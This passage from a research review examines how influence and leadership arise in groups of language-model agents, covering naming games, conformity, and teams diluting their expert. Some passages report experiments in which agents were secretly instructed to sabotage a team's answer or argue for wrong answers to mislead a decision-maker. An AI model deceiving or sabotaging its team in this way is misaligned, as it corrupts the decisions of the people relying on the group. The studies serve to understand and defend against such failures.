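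This is strong evidence against that arrangement, but it doesn't isolate the effect of having a manager, because the workers lost their forum at the same time. Testing a team with both a manager and a forum would separate the two effects. The orchestrator also ran on the same model as its workers, so a much stronger orchestrator might have done better. The tasks could explain the difference from the Flag Game. A flag is easier to identify once all the pieces are in one place, whereas agents looking for faster code can try different ideas at the same time and need a manager much less.

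### Leaders that nobody appoints

Teams without a manager can still divide up their work. In Anthropic's search for security flaws, the 45 agents chose where to look, built their own tools and specialized in particular kinds of flaw. With Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for independent agents assigned to fixed parts of the code. This comparison overstates the swarm's advantage, because the swarm processed about four times as much text and found roughly half of its flaws outside the areas assigned to the independent agents. Within those areas, the cost per flaw was similar. The two methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so they complemented each other.

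An agent could still take charge of such a team without being appointed. Wang and colleagues looked for this in 707 forum runs, all with agents that ran on the same model. In 149 runs, the agents gave at least eight instructions to teammates by name, but one agent gave most of them for the whole run in only five of these. All five involved small teams whose task was to locate the source of a groundwater contamination.

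The agents did not defer to whoever was winning. On the two tasks where Wang and colleagues checked this, the leading agent received 17.5% of the posts that agreed with a teammate and 17.5% of those that rejected one. The best-scoring agent's posts attracted only 1.26 times as many readers as an equal split would have given them.

Good ideas and habits spread anyway. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted another agent's new best solution within ten minutes. On the groundwater task, after one agent began announcing its experiments before running them, 88% of its teammates did the same, which helped them avoid duplicating work. Influence in these teams seems to have gone briefly to whichever agent had just posted something useful.

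Wang and colleagues read one of the five exceptions in full. Each of the five agents in that run could submit an answer only once every two minutes. One agent found a promising region to search. Eight minutes later, a different agent thanked it, divided up the search and told everyone which settings to leave alone. Over the next five hours, this organizer gave 31 of the run's 56 named instructions. When two teammates disagreed about a setting, it announced what each possible result of a test would mean and then ran the test itself. It also planned the order of the next submissions, with a step for each teammate.

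Later the organizer told the agent that had made the original discovery to wait. That agent agreed and complied. In the submission logs, its rate fell from 9.1 submissions per 20 minutes to 4.0 during the wait, then recovered to 8.3 afterward.

The organizer had power by Dahl's rule of thumb, since it got a teammate to do something that the teammate would not otherwise have done. It didn't clearly have control, because the teammate accepted the order but could have submitted anyway. Greater capability can't explain who led, because all five agents ran on the same model. The team finished fourth out of ten teams of its size, so there is no sign that the organizer gave it a large advantage.

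An emergent leader may even hold the group back. In *SILO-BENCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave each agent one piece of the data for a calculation and let teams of 2 to 100 agents organize themselves. They counted an agent as a leader if it received more than 1.5 times the average number of messages.

| What the task requires | Runs with a leader | Success with a leader | Success without one |
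|---|---|---|---|
| Combining separate results, such as finding the largest number | 27.5% | 56.8% | 62.1% |
| Passing results between neighbours, such as keeping a running total | 21.8% | 23.5% | 59.0% |
| Reorganizing all the data, such as sorting a list | 23.8% | 0% | 33.3% |

Liu and colleagues argue that on the hardest tasks, the agent at the centre had to process more data than it could handle. This explanation is plausible, but the table alone doesn't establish it. Large teams failed more often with or without a leader, and the best of the three models solved none of the hardest tasks once a team had 50 or more agents. If leaders also emerged more often in large teams, they would be associated with failure even if they didn't cause it. The table also seems to cover only some of the runs, since its figures imply a success rate of about 25% on the hardest tasks, but the best model averaged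 only 12%.

In one search for the largest number, 20 agents sent nearly all their messages to Agent 0. All ran on the same model and had the same instructions, apart from their number and data. Some tasks' instructions suggested that the group might choose a leader but didn't specify which agent. The agents most likely chose Agent 0 because 0 comes first, which let them agree without discussion. An observer who saw only the messages might easily have mistaken Agent 0 for the most capable agent.

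In *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks*, Auber (2026) looked for leaders among agents that had no task. Each agent controlled a small square of a shared picture and could see the whole. At first, 25 agents drew their own elaborate designs and ignored the larger picture. Once Auber limited how much they could describe, they began to converge, and some attracted more attention than others. The hierarchy was clearest when the agents also had to predict the picture and could see how accurate the others' predictions were. However, the agents in that version also imitated some agents more than others, so the design may have produced some of the hierarchy. Auber describes the experiments as preliminary.

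People have used the same system for decades, and one of their sessions shows how little an agent may need to do to become the centre of a network. A visitor at the Centre Pompidou in Paris simply left his square black. The other participants soon rearranged their patterns around it, until someone told him he had become the centre of attention. He greatly influenced the picture without any authority, and apparently without trying.

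### How links attract more links

When agents choose their own links, a small early advantage can grow. Suppose A is linked to B and to C, so A has two links and the others have one each. A newcomer, D, picks one partner, and its chance of picking each agent is proportional to the number of links that agent already has. It picks A half the time and B or C a quarter of the time each. If it picks A, A has three links, and the next newcomer is three times as likely to pick A as B. This process, called preferential attachment, doesn't depend on A's ability.

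The experiment by Zhang and Krishnamurthy combines a process of this kind with choices by the agents themselves. The network begins with four agents, two of each type, and grows for 100 steps. The types differ in their model, their role or both. Each step works roughly as follows:

1. A control program pairs an agent that will make a pitch with one that will receive it. A type that has communicated more so far has a better chance of selection.
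2. The first agent writes a paragraph to persuade the second to work with it.
3. The recipient sees the other agent's role and the name of its model. It accepts or refuses, and if it accepts, it decides how much text, how many rounds and how much reasoning to spend on the exchange.
4. After three such pitches, the program adds the results to the network and updates the odds for the next step.

The first stage builds some preferential attachment into the experiment, and a simple example can isolate its effect. Suppose there are ten strong agents and ten weak ones, and recipients have granted the strong agents 40 of the 60 units of communication so far. The program adds a baseline of 1.5 units per agent so that every agent keeps some chance of selection. When it picks an existing agent to make a pitch, it has a (40 + 15)/(60 + 30), or 61%, chance of picking a strong one.

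If recipients treat both types alike, the strong agents get 61% of the new communication on average, less than the 67% they had before, so their lead shrinks. If recipients grant a strong agent twice as much as a weak one, the strong agents' expected share over three pitches is about 72%, and their lead grows. The gap therefore lasts only if recipients prefer strong agents and the odds also favour those agents.

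Recipients did have preferences. Zhang and Krishnamurthy compared larger or newer models from the GPT, Gemini and Llama families with smaller or older ones. The stronger type was usually more central, as measured by how much communication each type sent relative to what it received. Proprietary models were also generally more central than open ones.

Assigned roles could also produce a gap. When all the agents ran on the same Gemini model, explainers became more central than verifiers, and agents that argued for a position became more central than those that argued against it. When Zhang and Krishnamurthy then gave the stronger model to the less central role in each pair, the weaker agents were still usually more central. The researchers call this a glass-ceiling effect, after the invisible barriers that keep qualified people out of top jobs.

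These results don't show that agents can recognize ability, because recipients saw the models' names and may have favoured the stronger ones on reputation. A rerun with the names hidden would test that. Some of the gap may come from the roles rather than from any barrier, since an explainer's job is to send information and a verifier's is to check it.

Central agents did have some influence. In a further experiment, Zhang and Krishnamurthy fixed the finished networks and tracked how true and false information spread over five rounds of discussion. False claims reached more of the network when they started with central agents than when they started at the edge, and accurate information from central agents also spread more effectively. Weakening the link from the favoured role to the other role improved the answers somewhat when the favoured agents were less reliable, and made them worse when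 the favoured agents were more reliable. Recipients could refuse a connection only while the network was forming. During discussion, every agent received messages over all of its incoming links but still gave its own answer.

Agents may also choose to connect with another agent for reasons unrelated to its work. Hilbert's *Multi-AI-Agent Social Networks* describes experiments in which agents with invented human identities chose their own connections. They tended to choose agents similar to themselves, and those without a college education reached out to college-educated ones more than the reverse. ChatGPT agents sorted themselves by similarity the most, while Gemini agents formed the most fragmented networks. A single invented biographical detail could therefore affect an agent's position in such a network.

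### Attention without agreement

An agent can also attract attention because the others think it is wrong. *The Spiral of Attention* reports 32 discussions among language-model agents. Some discussions included a disruptive member, either an emotionally negative "Cynic" or a "Contrarian" that raised logical objections. The Cynic received 60.8% of the replies and the Contrarian 34.4%, compared with the 25% each agent would have received if replies had been spread equally.

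The Gini coefficient for replies was 0.385 in discussions with the Cynic, compared with 0.026 in discussions without a disruptive agent. The highest possible value with four agents is 0.75, so replies were quite concentrated. The Cynic would look like the leader on a map of who replied to whom.

However, the other agents gave the Cynic a great deal of attention without adopting its view. It may still have affected the discussion by drawing replies away from other members and topics. Comparing the final decisions of groups with and without the Cynic would show whether this changed the outcome.

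The same problem would arise on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Replies there are easy to count, but a post with a thousand replies might come from an agent that the others follow or from one they want to stop. An observer would have to check what the agents that replied did afterwards to tell which.

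## Testing whose choice a group adopts when no answer is correct

When a group adopts one agent's proposal, it may be following that agent, or it may have recognized a good proposal. Giving the group a choice in which no option is better than another rules out the second explanation. Teams of agents often make choices like this, such as which date format to use or what to name a shared file.

### The naming game

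The usual test of this kind is the naming game, which the AI researcher Luc Steels introduced in 1995. In the version that Minegishi and colleagues ran, a trial goes as follows:

1. There are 24 agents, eight on each of three models from one family, such as Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5.
2. Each model gets its own meaningless five-letter label, such as "fmhja". Every agent starts with a memory that holds 20 copies of its model's label.
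3. A program picks a speaker and a listener at random. The speaker sees its memory and a shuffled list of the three labels, and outputs one of them.
4. The listener adds that label to its memory and drops the oldest one. The speaker's memory stays the same.
5. The program repeats this up to 1,440 times, which is 60 rounds of 24 exchanges.

The instructions state only that both players are choosing a label for the same thing in repeated interactions. They don't offer a reward, ask for agreement or identify the models, so reputation can't help a model get its label adopted, though it might have in Zhang and Krishnamurthy's experiment. Talking more or holding a central position can't help either, because the program picks speakers at random.

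### The largest model usually wins

Minegishi and colleagues ran 108 trials with each of seven model families: two from OpenAI (GPT-4.1 and GPT-5), two from Google (Gemini and Gemma 4), two from Alibaba (Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3.5) and one from Anthropic (Claude 5). In all seven, the strongest model's label won most often, followed by the middle model's and then the weakest model's. With Gemma 4, the strongest model's label won 78% of trials, although that model ran only a third of the agents. The weakest model's label still won 7% to 9% of trials in the three families with openly available models (Gemma 4 and the two Qwen families).

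In a simpler version with two labels and a memory of six, 12 agents on a larger model met 12 on a smaller one. The larger model won 67% of 48 trials for GPT-5 and Gemma 4, 81% for Claude 5 and 83% for Qwen 3.5. Longer memories helped the larger model in the open families but hardly changed GPT-5's rate. Qwen 2.5's larger model won 56% of trials with a memory of six and 92% with a memory of 40.

Among three models from different families, each with about 30 billion parameters, none clearly led. Gemma 4 31B won 39% of trials, Qwen 2.5 32B won 36% and Qwen 3.5 27B won 25%. Size explains this better than benchmark scores do. Gemma 4 31B scores 85.2% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and Qwen 2.5 32B scores 69.0%, yet the two won almost equally often. Within a family, size and benchmark scores rise together, so the main experiment can't separate their effects.

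### An equation for the group's drift

To explain these results, Minegishi and colleagues give each model an assertion strength, w, which measures how strongly it favours whatever label is most common in its memory. They then describe how each label's share of the group's output changes:

dxₖ/dτ = xₖ (wₖxₖ − Σₗ wₗxₗ²)

Here xₖ is label k's share and wₖ is the strength of the model that started with it. One unit of the time τ is about 20 rounds, enough to replace an agent's whole memory. The product wₖxₖ is the label's pull, and the sum is the average pull across all the agents' outputs. A label gains share when its pull is above this average and loses share when it is below.

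For Gemma 4, the fitted strengths are 3.44, 3.19 and 2.52. If each label has a third of the output, the average pull is 1.017, and the first step looks like this:

| Model that started with the label | Strength | Pull | Pull minus average | Rate of change in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B (large) | 3.44 | 1.147 | +0.130 | +0.043 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B (medium) | 3.19 | 1.063 | +0.047 | +0.016 |
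| Gemma 4 E4B (small) | 2.52 | 0.840 | −0.177 | −0.059 |

If those rates stayed constant for 20 rounds, the shares would go from 33.3% each to 37.7%, 34.9% and 27.4%. But the changes speed up, because a label attracts agents more strongly as its share grows.

The equation leaves out chance, so when the models start with equal shares, it always predicts a win for the strongest one, which lost 22% of the Gemma trials. Its predictions of each round's change correlated with the actual changes at 0.65 for Gemma 4 and slightly less for the two Qwen families. The fit is reasonable, but the strengths were estimated from the same runs, so it doesn't show that the equation can predict a new population. For the models available only through their developers' services, the method couldn't distinguish the large model's strength from the medium one's.

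The equation also fits poorly in the trials where the small model's label won. It ties a label's strength to the model that started with it, but a large model that has switched to the small model's label repeats it as persistently as it would its own. Minegishi and colleagues tried a version that ties a label's strength to the agents currently using it. This version described those trials better but no longer explained why the large model's label usually wins. The original equation is therefore best treated as a description of the early part of a trial.

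### How many weaker agents it would take

Equal numbers are a favourable start for the stronger model. Suppose only two labels are in play, and the Gemma models with strengths 3.44 and 2.52 started with them. If the stronger model's label has share x, it grows only when

3.44x > 2.52(1 − x), which means x > 2.52/5.96 ≈ 0.42.

If the stronger model's share is below about 42%, the weaker model's label grows instead, so a large enough majority of weaker agents would beat the stronger ones. In a group of 24, 14 weaker agents would be just enough. This is an inference from the equation. The experiment did not test it, because every mixed population started with equal numbers of each model.

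The same calculation gives very different answers for the other two families:

| Family | Strength, large and small model | MMLU-Pro, large and small model | Share above which the large model's label grows | Small-model agents needed to win, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 3.44 and 2.52 | 85.2% and 69.4% | 42% | 14 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.01 and 0.80 | 69.0% and 56.3% | 21% | 19 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.91 and 0.22 | 86.7% and 82.5% | 7% | 23 |

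The two Qwen 3.5 models have the closest benchmark scores but by far the largest gap in strength. The equation implies that the small model's agents would have to make up nearly the whole group to match the large model's influence, although the scores alone would suggest that far fewer would be enough. The exact numbers are not very reliable, because the large model's agents in such a lopsided group would soon be repeating the majority's label, and the equation fails when that happens.

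There is some evidence that a majority can override a model's built-in preference in groups of identical agents. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) had 50 agents choose between two positions while seeing what all the others had chosen. Agents running on Gemma 3 27B favoured "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification" when the group started evenly split. When 70% started on "biological sex classification", some runs ended on each position, and when 90% did, virtually every run stayed with that majority. But when the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, groups running on the same model always ended on renewable energy, however few agents started there.

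### Why a larger model might win

An agent with a strength of zero outputs each label as often as the label appears in its memory. If one of two labels fills 60% of the memory, the agent outputs that label 60% of the time. An agent with the small Gemma model's strength outputs it 72% of the time, and one with the large model's strength outputs it 77% of the time. In the early rounds, when each agent's memory still holds mostly its own model's label, the large model keeps repeating that label while the small one starts to output the other label some of the time.

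Minegishi and colleagues conjecture that this comes from in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt. Larger models are generally better at in-context learning, and repeating the most common label in a list is a very simple case of it.

Earlier work with older models is consistent with this. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) tested groups of 50 identical agents that had to choose between two equivalent options. The more capable models followed the majority more closely. Groups on Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo agreed completely in all 20 simulations, while groups on the weaker Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

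If this is the reason for the large model's advantage, its agents lead without being attached to their first view, unlike stubborn agents in the Friedkin-Johnsen model. In the naming game, the large model's agents also moved towards the middle before the group settled. A single strong agent among 23 weaker ones would soon have a memory full of the others' label, and would then repeat that label more faithfully than they did. It would therefore fail the test for control, which requires one agent to prevail against all the rest. This is also an inference, but it would be easy to check.

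Testing the conjecture requires measuring each model's strength outside the group. Someone could give each model a fixed memory, with 12 copies of one label and 8 of another, record what it outputs over many tries, and use the results to predict which model wins in new populations. A better test would separate consistency from capability. Raising a large model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, should make it less consistent and reduce its influence. Telling a small model to always repeat the most common label in its memory should make it more consistent and increase its influence. If the small model then won, an agent wouldn't need to be capable to lead such a group.

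A larger model may not be more consistent than a smaller one from another family. De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, measured how often a listener accepted a word already in its vocabulary. At the highest temperature, Mistral 7B did so nearly every time, Llama 3.1 8B 55% of the time and Phi-3 14B, the largest of the three, only 30%. Part of the gap may come from the wording, though. The models were asked whether to add the word to the list, and "no" is a sensible answer if the word is already there.

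### Agreement without a leader

Groups whose agents all run on the same model also reach agreement, so agreement alone doesn't show that any agent led. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) explains that they agree because one agent's arbitrary choice enters another's memory as evidence, which makes the second agent more likely to repeat it. When the group has no preference between the labels, luck determines which one wins.

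A slight shared preference matters more in larger groups, because random variation averages out. When GPT-4o agents chose between "Dog" and "Cat", groups of eight settled on either one, but groups of 800 consistently settled on "Cat". Tanaka derives an approximate formula in which the odds of the favoured label winning rise exponentially with group size. If a preference gives a label a 62% chance of winning among 8 agents, the formula predicts a chance of more than 99% among 80.

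Such a preference may not show when an agent is tested alone. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) used a version in which two agents chose at the same time, gaining 100 points each if they matched and losing 50 each if they didn't. Agents remembered their last five exchanges. With an empty memory, Llama 3.1 70B chose the letters Q and M about equally often, but groups of Llama agents favoured M. The preference appeared after mixed experiences. An agent that had played M against a partner's Q, then Q against a partner's M, chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time.

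In a mixed population, a model could easily seem influential just because it started with a label the group favoured. Minegishi and colleagues guarded against this by rotating the labels among the models, so that each model started with each label in some trials.

Ashery and colleagues also tested whether a few agents could overturn a convention that everyone else had settled on. These committed agents followed a script and always used the other letter. The share of committed agents needed to convert the whole group depended on the model and on which letter the group had started with, ranging from 2% with Llama 3 70B to 67% with Llama 2 70B. In comparable experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%.

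The 2% figure, one agent in a population of 48, is little evidence of control because that agent was moving the group away from a letter the group held only weakly. Groups on Llama 3.1 70B abandoned their weaker letter without any committed agents. By Dahl's rule of thumb, an agent that pushes a group where it was about to go anyway has little power over it. The committed agents also only repeated their own choice, so any influence they had came from ignoring what the other agents chose.

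Group size can even reverse the outcome. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) recorded how four models responded to every possible memory, which let them simulate far larger groups than they could run directly. Individual Llama 3.1 agents preferred the word "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". For a given model and choice of words, every group above a threshold size that reached agreement settled on the same word. The threshold was as low as two agents in some cases and around 10,000 in others.

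A result from 24 agents may therefore not hold for thousands. Minegishi and colleagues varied the size of their Gemma 4 groups from 3 to 24, and the large model won more trials than either of the other models at every size and memory length. With a memory of 20, it won 69%, 50%, 53% and 83% of trials as the groups grew. Each rate is based on 36 trials, and there is no steady trend.

Another objection, made by Barrie and Törnberg (2025) in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, is that such results can't be told apart from models reproducing what they learned about the naming game in training. The *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) points out that the strength and direction of a group's preference differ from model to model, which memory of the game alone would hardly explain. The objection has less force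 against the mixed-model results, because a model that recognizes the game may know that players usually converge, but it can't infer from this whose meaningless label to choose.

### From labels to real disagreements

Agents in the mixed-model experiment exchanged single labels and couldn't give reasons, so how well a model argues and how easily it is persuaded couldn't affect the result. Letting agents explain their choices doesn't necessarily change the dynamics. When Flint and colleagues allowed short justifications, the effects of group size remained, although all the agents in a group still ran on the same model.

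In *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026), groups of 32 agents exchanged written messages over fixed networks, each message containing a position and one supporting reason. On political statements, the groups often drifted to the right, whereas on mathematics problems the agents with the correct answer influenced the others most. For the political statements, each agent had a profile based on a real person, but all the agents in a group ran on the same model, so the drift may come from that model's own leaning. Nobody seems to have had groups that mix different models discuss, in free text, a question without a correct answer, which would be the test most relevant to ordinary discussions among agents.

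Random pairing also gives every agent equal access to all the others, which most networks don't, and agents respond to how many contacts they have as well as to what those contacts do. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) told Mistral 7B agents how many of the accounts they followed had shared a post. When 2 out of 10 had, an agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 out of 100 had, an agent shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. An assertion strength measured in a fully mixed group could therefore be badly wrong for an agent with only a few neighbours, or for one at the centre of a star network.

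Finally, the agents lost nothing by giving up their own labels, so they had no reason to resist. The larger models' success therefore shows influence over indifferent agents, which falls short of control. Rewarding each agent only when the group adopts that agent's label would test whether the larger models still win when the others have a reason to resist.

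## Testing whether a group follows its best-informed member

The naming game had no right answer, so no agent could know better than the others. Most groups of agents work on questions that do have right answers, so it matters whether influence goes to the agent that knows the answer. That agent need not be the most capable one, because a small model that has read the relevant file can know more about a question than a large model that hasn't.

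### Comparing a team with its best member

The basic test is to have every agent answer alone, then let the group discuss the same questions and give a joint answer. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, measure the shortfall with the relative synergy gap:

relative synergy gap = (best member's score − team's score) / best member's score

For tasks scored by error, the gap is the team's error minus its best member's error, divided by the best member's error. With either kind of scoring, a gap of zero means the team matched its best member, and a negative gap means it did better.

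The result depends heavily on what counts as the best member. In one team of four agents, GPT-5 alone correctly answered 29% of a sample from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge. The team answered 28%, a score about 3% lower than GPT-5's. But different agents solved different questions, and at least one of the four was right on 47.5% of them. The team's score was 41% lower than if it had always picked a right answer when one of its agents had it. The 3% gap is the better guide to whether the team was worth having, while the 41% gap shows how much of its agents' knowledge the team failed to use.

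### How a team dilutes its expert

Pappu, El and colleagues had teams of four agents discuss each problem for four rounds, with no manager and no assigned roles. Each agent then gave a final answer, and the majority decided.

Three of the tasks came from research on human teams. In two of them, the team ranks 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash on the Moon or a fire on a yacht, and its error is the distance between its ranking and one by real experts. In the third, the team ranks four candidates for student president, and the facts known to every agent favor the wrong one. The researchers gave all the expert information to one agent. In some runs they also told the team which agent that was.

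| Task | Error of expert alone | Team not told who the expert is | Team told who the expert is | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon crash | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Yacht fire | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student president | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

Four experts together did about as well as one alone, so discussion itself did no harm. Groups did worse when only one agent had the information.

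A team can fail to identify its expert, or it can know who the expert is and fail to use it. When the team is told who the expert is, any improvement measures the first failure and the remaining shortfall measures the second. On the Moon task, telling the team made no difference, so practically all of the shortfall came from not using the expert. On the student election task, telling the team removed about 1.6 of the 3.5 points of extra error, so both failures contributed.

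The agents were explicitly instructed to adopt the expert's complete ranking, change it only for a specific reason, and avoid averaging, but they compromised anyway. In one discussion, the expert refused to move a heating unit up the list because the crew would be on the sunlit side of the Moon in heated spacesuits. A teammate had suggested 7th place, and another agent responded to the objection by proposing 8th.

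Teams whose non-experts compromised more had larger gaps on the Moon and election tasks (correlations of 0.55 and 0.69), and teams whose non-experts deferred had smaller ones. This doesn't prove that compromise caused the errors, since teams that started further apart may have both compromised more and ended up further from the truth. Better evidence comes from a run in which an automatic search for better instructions ended up telling the agents to copy the expert exactly. The error on the Moon task fell from 23.2 to 16.8, compared with 13.6 for the expert alone. The agents could defer, but they needed something close to an order, and a team has little reason to hold a discussion if it just copies one member.

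The gap also widened as teams grew from two to four to eight agents, which averaging might explain. If the expert ranks the heater 13th, every other agent ranks it 5th, and the team averages the rankings equally, the heater ends up 9th in a team of two, 7th in a team of four and 6th in a team of eight. The extra agents add no information, but each one reduces the expert's weight. If they run on the same model, they may not even add independent opinions. In a test based on the card game Hanabi, *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) found that three copies of Claude Opus 5.5 were worth only about 1.1 independent observers.

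The same tendency protects a team from sabotage. When Pappu, El and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to ruin the result, the team did hardly any worse. They suggest that the group diluted the saboteur's influence just as it had diluted the expert's. Any single member would find it difficult to control a group like this, whether that member is right or wrong.

Compromise can be a better policy than following the best-informed member. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports that a team of five small models beat its members at rough numerical estimates, but mixed teams did not beat their strongest member on problems where one member's right answer is enough. When estimates are averaged, those that are too high and too low partly cancel out, but averaging a right answer with a wrong one usually gives a wrong answer.

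The agents in the ranking tasks ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, two small models that are now old. The expert had more information than its teammates but no more ability, so these tasks can't show whether a group would have followed a much stronger model.

### Newer models lose less

Pappu, El and colleagues also tested mixed teams on 100 questions from each of five machine-learning benchmarks. These teams included some much better models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. In these tests, the "expert" changed from question to question.

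| Benchmark | Vote without discussion | Team not told who the expert is | Team told who the expert is | Best member | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 83% | 86% | 86% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 73% | 76% | 83% | 78% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 44% | 51% | 60% | 52% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14% | 28% | 36% | 29% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 61% | 63% | 75% | 73.5% | 79% |

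In the paper's table, teams that did not know who the expert was lost 6.3% to 41.1% compared with the perfect chooser. The table therefore doesn't support the paper's best-known result, that teams lose this much even when they know who the expert is. For teams that did know, the same formula gives losses of about 4% to 24%. These teams also beat their best member on four of the five benchmarks, but the comparison wasn't fair because the researchers used the answer key to decide which agent to name as the expert.

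Without that help, the teams fell behind their best member by two points or less on four benchmarks, which is one or two questions out of 100. The only large loss, 10.5 points, was on MATH-500, where the team consisted of GPT-4o-mini and three even weaker models. On Humanity's Last Exam, discussion doubled the score from 14% to 28%, although none of GPT-5's three teammates scored more than 15% alone. The teammates probably often replaced their own answers with GPT-5's. Accuracy alone can't prove that, but rerunning the discussion with GPT-5's opening answer changed would.

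The remaining losses also have a different cause than in the Moon task. On three of the five benchmarks, telling teams who the expert was closed more than half the gap to the perfect chooser, so those teams mainly struggled to identify which member to believe.

### Confidence as a substitute for knowledge

An agent can't look up which of its teammates is right, so it has to judge by other signs. Bause and colleagues show that, under the Friedkin-Johnsen model, a group's final view is a weighted average of the agents' opening views. The weights in their five-agent discussions changed from question to question, so they compare such a group to a mixture of experts, an AI system in which a trained component decides how much each of several specialist models counts. In a discussion, the weights emerge without anyone training a component to set them.

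Much of the weighting tracked the agents' confidence. Bause and colleagues scored an agent's confidence from 0, if it spread its probability evenly across the answers, to 1, if it put all of it on one answer. An agent's confidence relative to its most confident rival predicted its influence better than its confidence alone. Using these measures and a few other features, a statistical model predicted whether an agent would be the most influential in its group with 90% accuracy. Always guessing "no" would be right about 80% of the time in groups of five.

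Weighting members by confidence can lead a group to the right answer even when most members favor a wrong one. Suppose that, on a question with four options, one agent puts 90% on the right answer, while four others each put 50% on the same wrong answer and 10% on the right one. A plain average puts 41% on the wrong answer and 26% on the right one, whereas following the most confident member gives the right answer.

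Bause and colleagues also derive a condition for a team to beat its best member:

specialization gain + local diversity > routing regret

All three terms use a loss that is 0 for a prediction that is certain and right. The specialization gain is how much the average loss would fall if each question were answered by the best agent for it, rather than all of them by the best overall agent. Local diversity is the spread among the agents' views, which helps because averaging cancels some of their errors. Routing regret is the loss added by giving weight to agents other than the best one for the question.

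An invented example shows how an overconfident weak agent can reverse the result. A strong and a weak agent answer yes-or-no questions, half on history and half on chemistry, and the more confident agent gets three-quarters of the weight. The strong agent puts 80% on the right answer in history and 60% in chemistry, while the weak agent puts 40% on it in history and 80% in chemistry. For yes-or-no questions, the loss is twice the square of the probability on the wrong answer, so the strong agent's average loss is 0.20.

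Now make the weak agent overconfident in history, so that it puts only 10% on the right answer and 90% on the wrong one.

| | Weak agent unsure in history | Weak agent overconfident in history |
|---|---|---|
| Specialization gain | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Local diversity | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Routing regret | 0.11 | 0.61 |
| Team's loss | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Strong agent's loss | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The weak agent favours the same answers in both columns and only its confidence changes, but the team goes from beating the strong agent to getting every history question wrong.

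In the real discussions, more competent agents tended to have more influence, so confidence carried some information about competence. But an agent's assigned role, such as mathematician or careless student, also affected its influence. When confident agents lead a network, its performance depends on how well their confidence matches their knowledge.

### Whether being right makes an agent more persuasive

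El and colleagues found a more encouraging pattern on mathematics problems, where the agents with the right answer had the most influence. Their groups chose between two possible answers, and the majority switched from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong. The researchers also estimated, for each of four models, how strongly a neighbour influenced an agent's next answer.

The advantage was small, though. The fitted values imply that, between agents with a friendly link, a neighbour with the right answer had 11% more influence than one with the wrong answer for GPT-4o-mini, and 12% to 17% more for the other three models, which are all small. At those strengths, ten neighbours with the wrong answer would still outweigh eight with the right one, so being right didn't let an agent lead a group that was heavily against it.

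Other experiments give conflicting results on whether seeing other agents' answers helps. In *CONCAT* (2026), agents that first answered alone and then saw two other answers switched from right to wrong over 15% more often than from wrong to right. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), switches to the right answer outnumbered switches away from it by about 18 to 1 when ten agents discussed hard arithmetic problems. The teams still gained little, because the agents mostly moved to whichever answer was already the most common. This corrects individual agents when the most common answer is right, but it doesn't change the team's majority answer. When the most common answer is wrong, the few agents that had the right one may abandon it.

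Capable agents can also be persuasive when they are wrong. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) had one agent decide after reading the answers and reasons of five peers, some of which had secret instructions to argue for a wrong answer. Most decision-makers resisted one or two misleading peers, but their accuracy collapsed once there were three.

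The peers' ability mattered as well as their number. A decision-maker on Qwen2.5 7B did worse when its three misleading peers ran on the larger Qwen2.5 14B instead of its own model. A decision-maker on the 14B model did better when its misleading peers ran on the 7B one. The decision-maker could judge its peers only by their writing, so the larger model's arguments must have looked better. On questions with clear evidence in the text, the 14B model's accuracy was also about 10 percentage points lower when a single misleading peer wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence.

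The models were also small or old, and a current one might not be fooled by such arguments. The findings don't contradict those of El and colleagues, whose agents all tried to answer correctly. An honest agent can probably give a good reason more easily when its answer is right. Ko and colleagues removed that advantage by ordering capable agents to defend false answers, and more capable agents then did more damage.

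### When the decisive fact belongs to one agent

A hidden-profile task tests whether a group can use information that its members haven't yet shared with each other. The facts that all members know favour the wrong option, and each fact needed to identify the right one is known to only one member. The student election was a hidden-profile task.

Anthropic gave such tasks to groups of four agents, which had to choose between two options in decisions such as hiring or buying property. Each model played 400 episodes. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose the right option in about 85% of them, while groups using the other models did so in 17% to 36%. Random guessing would have given 50%, so the shared facts misled most groups. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time.

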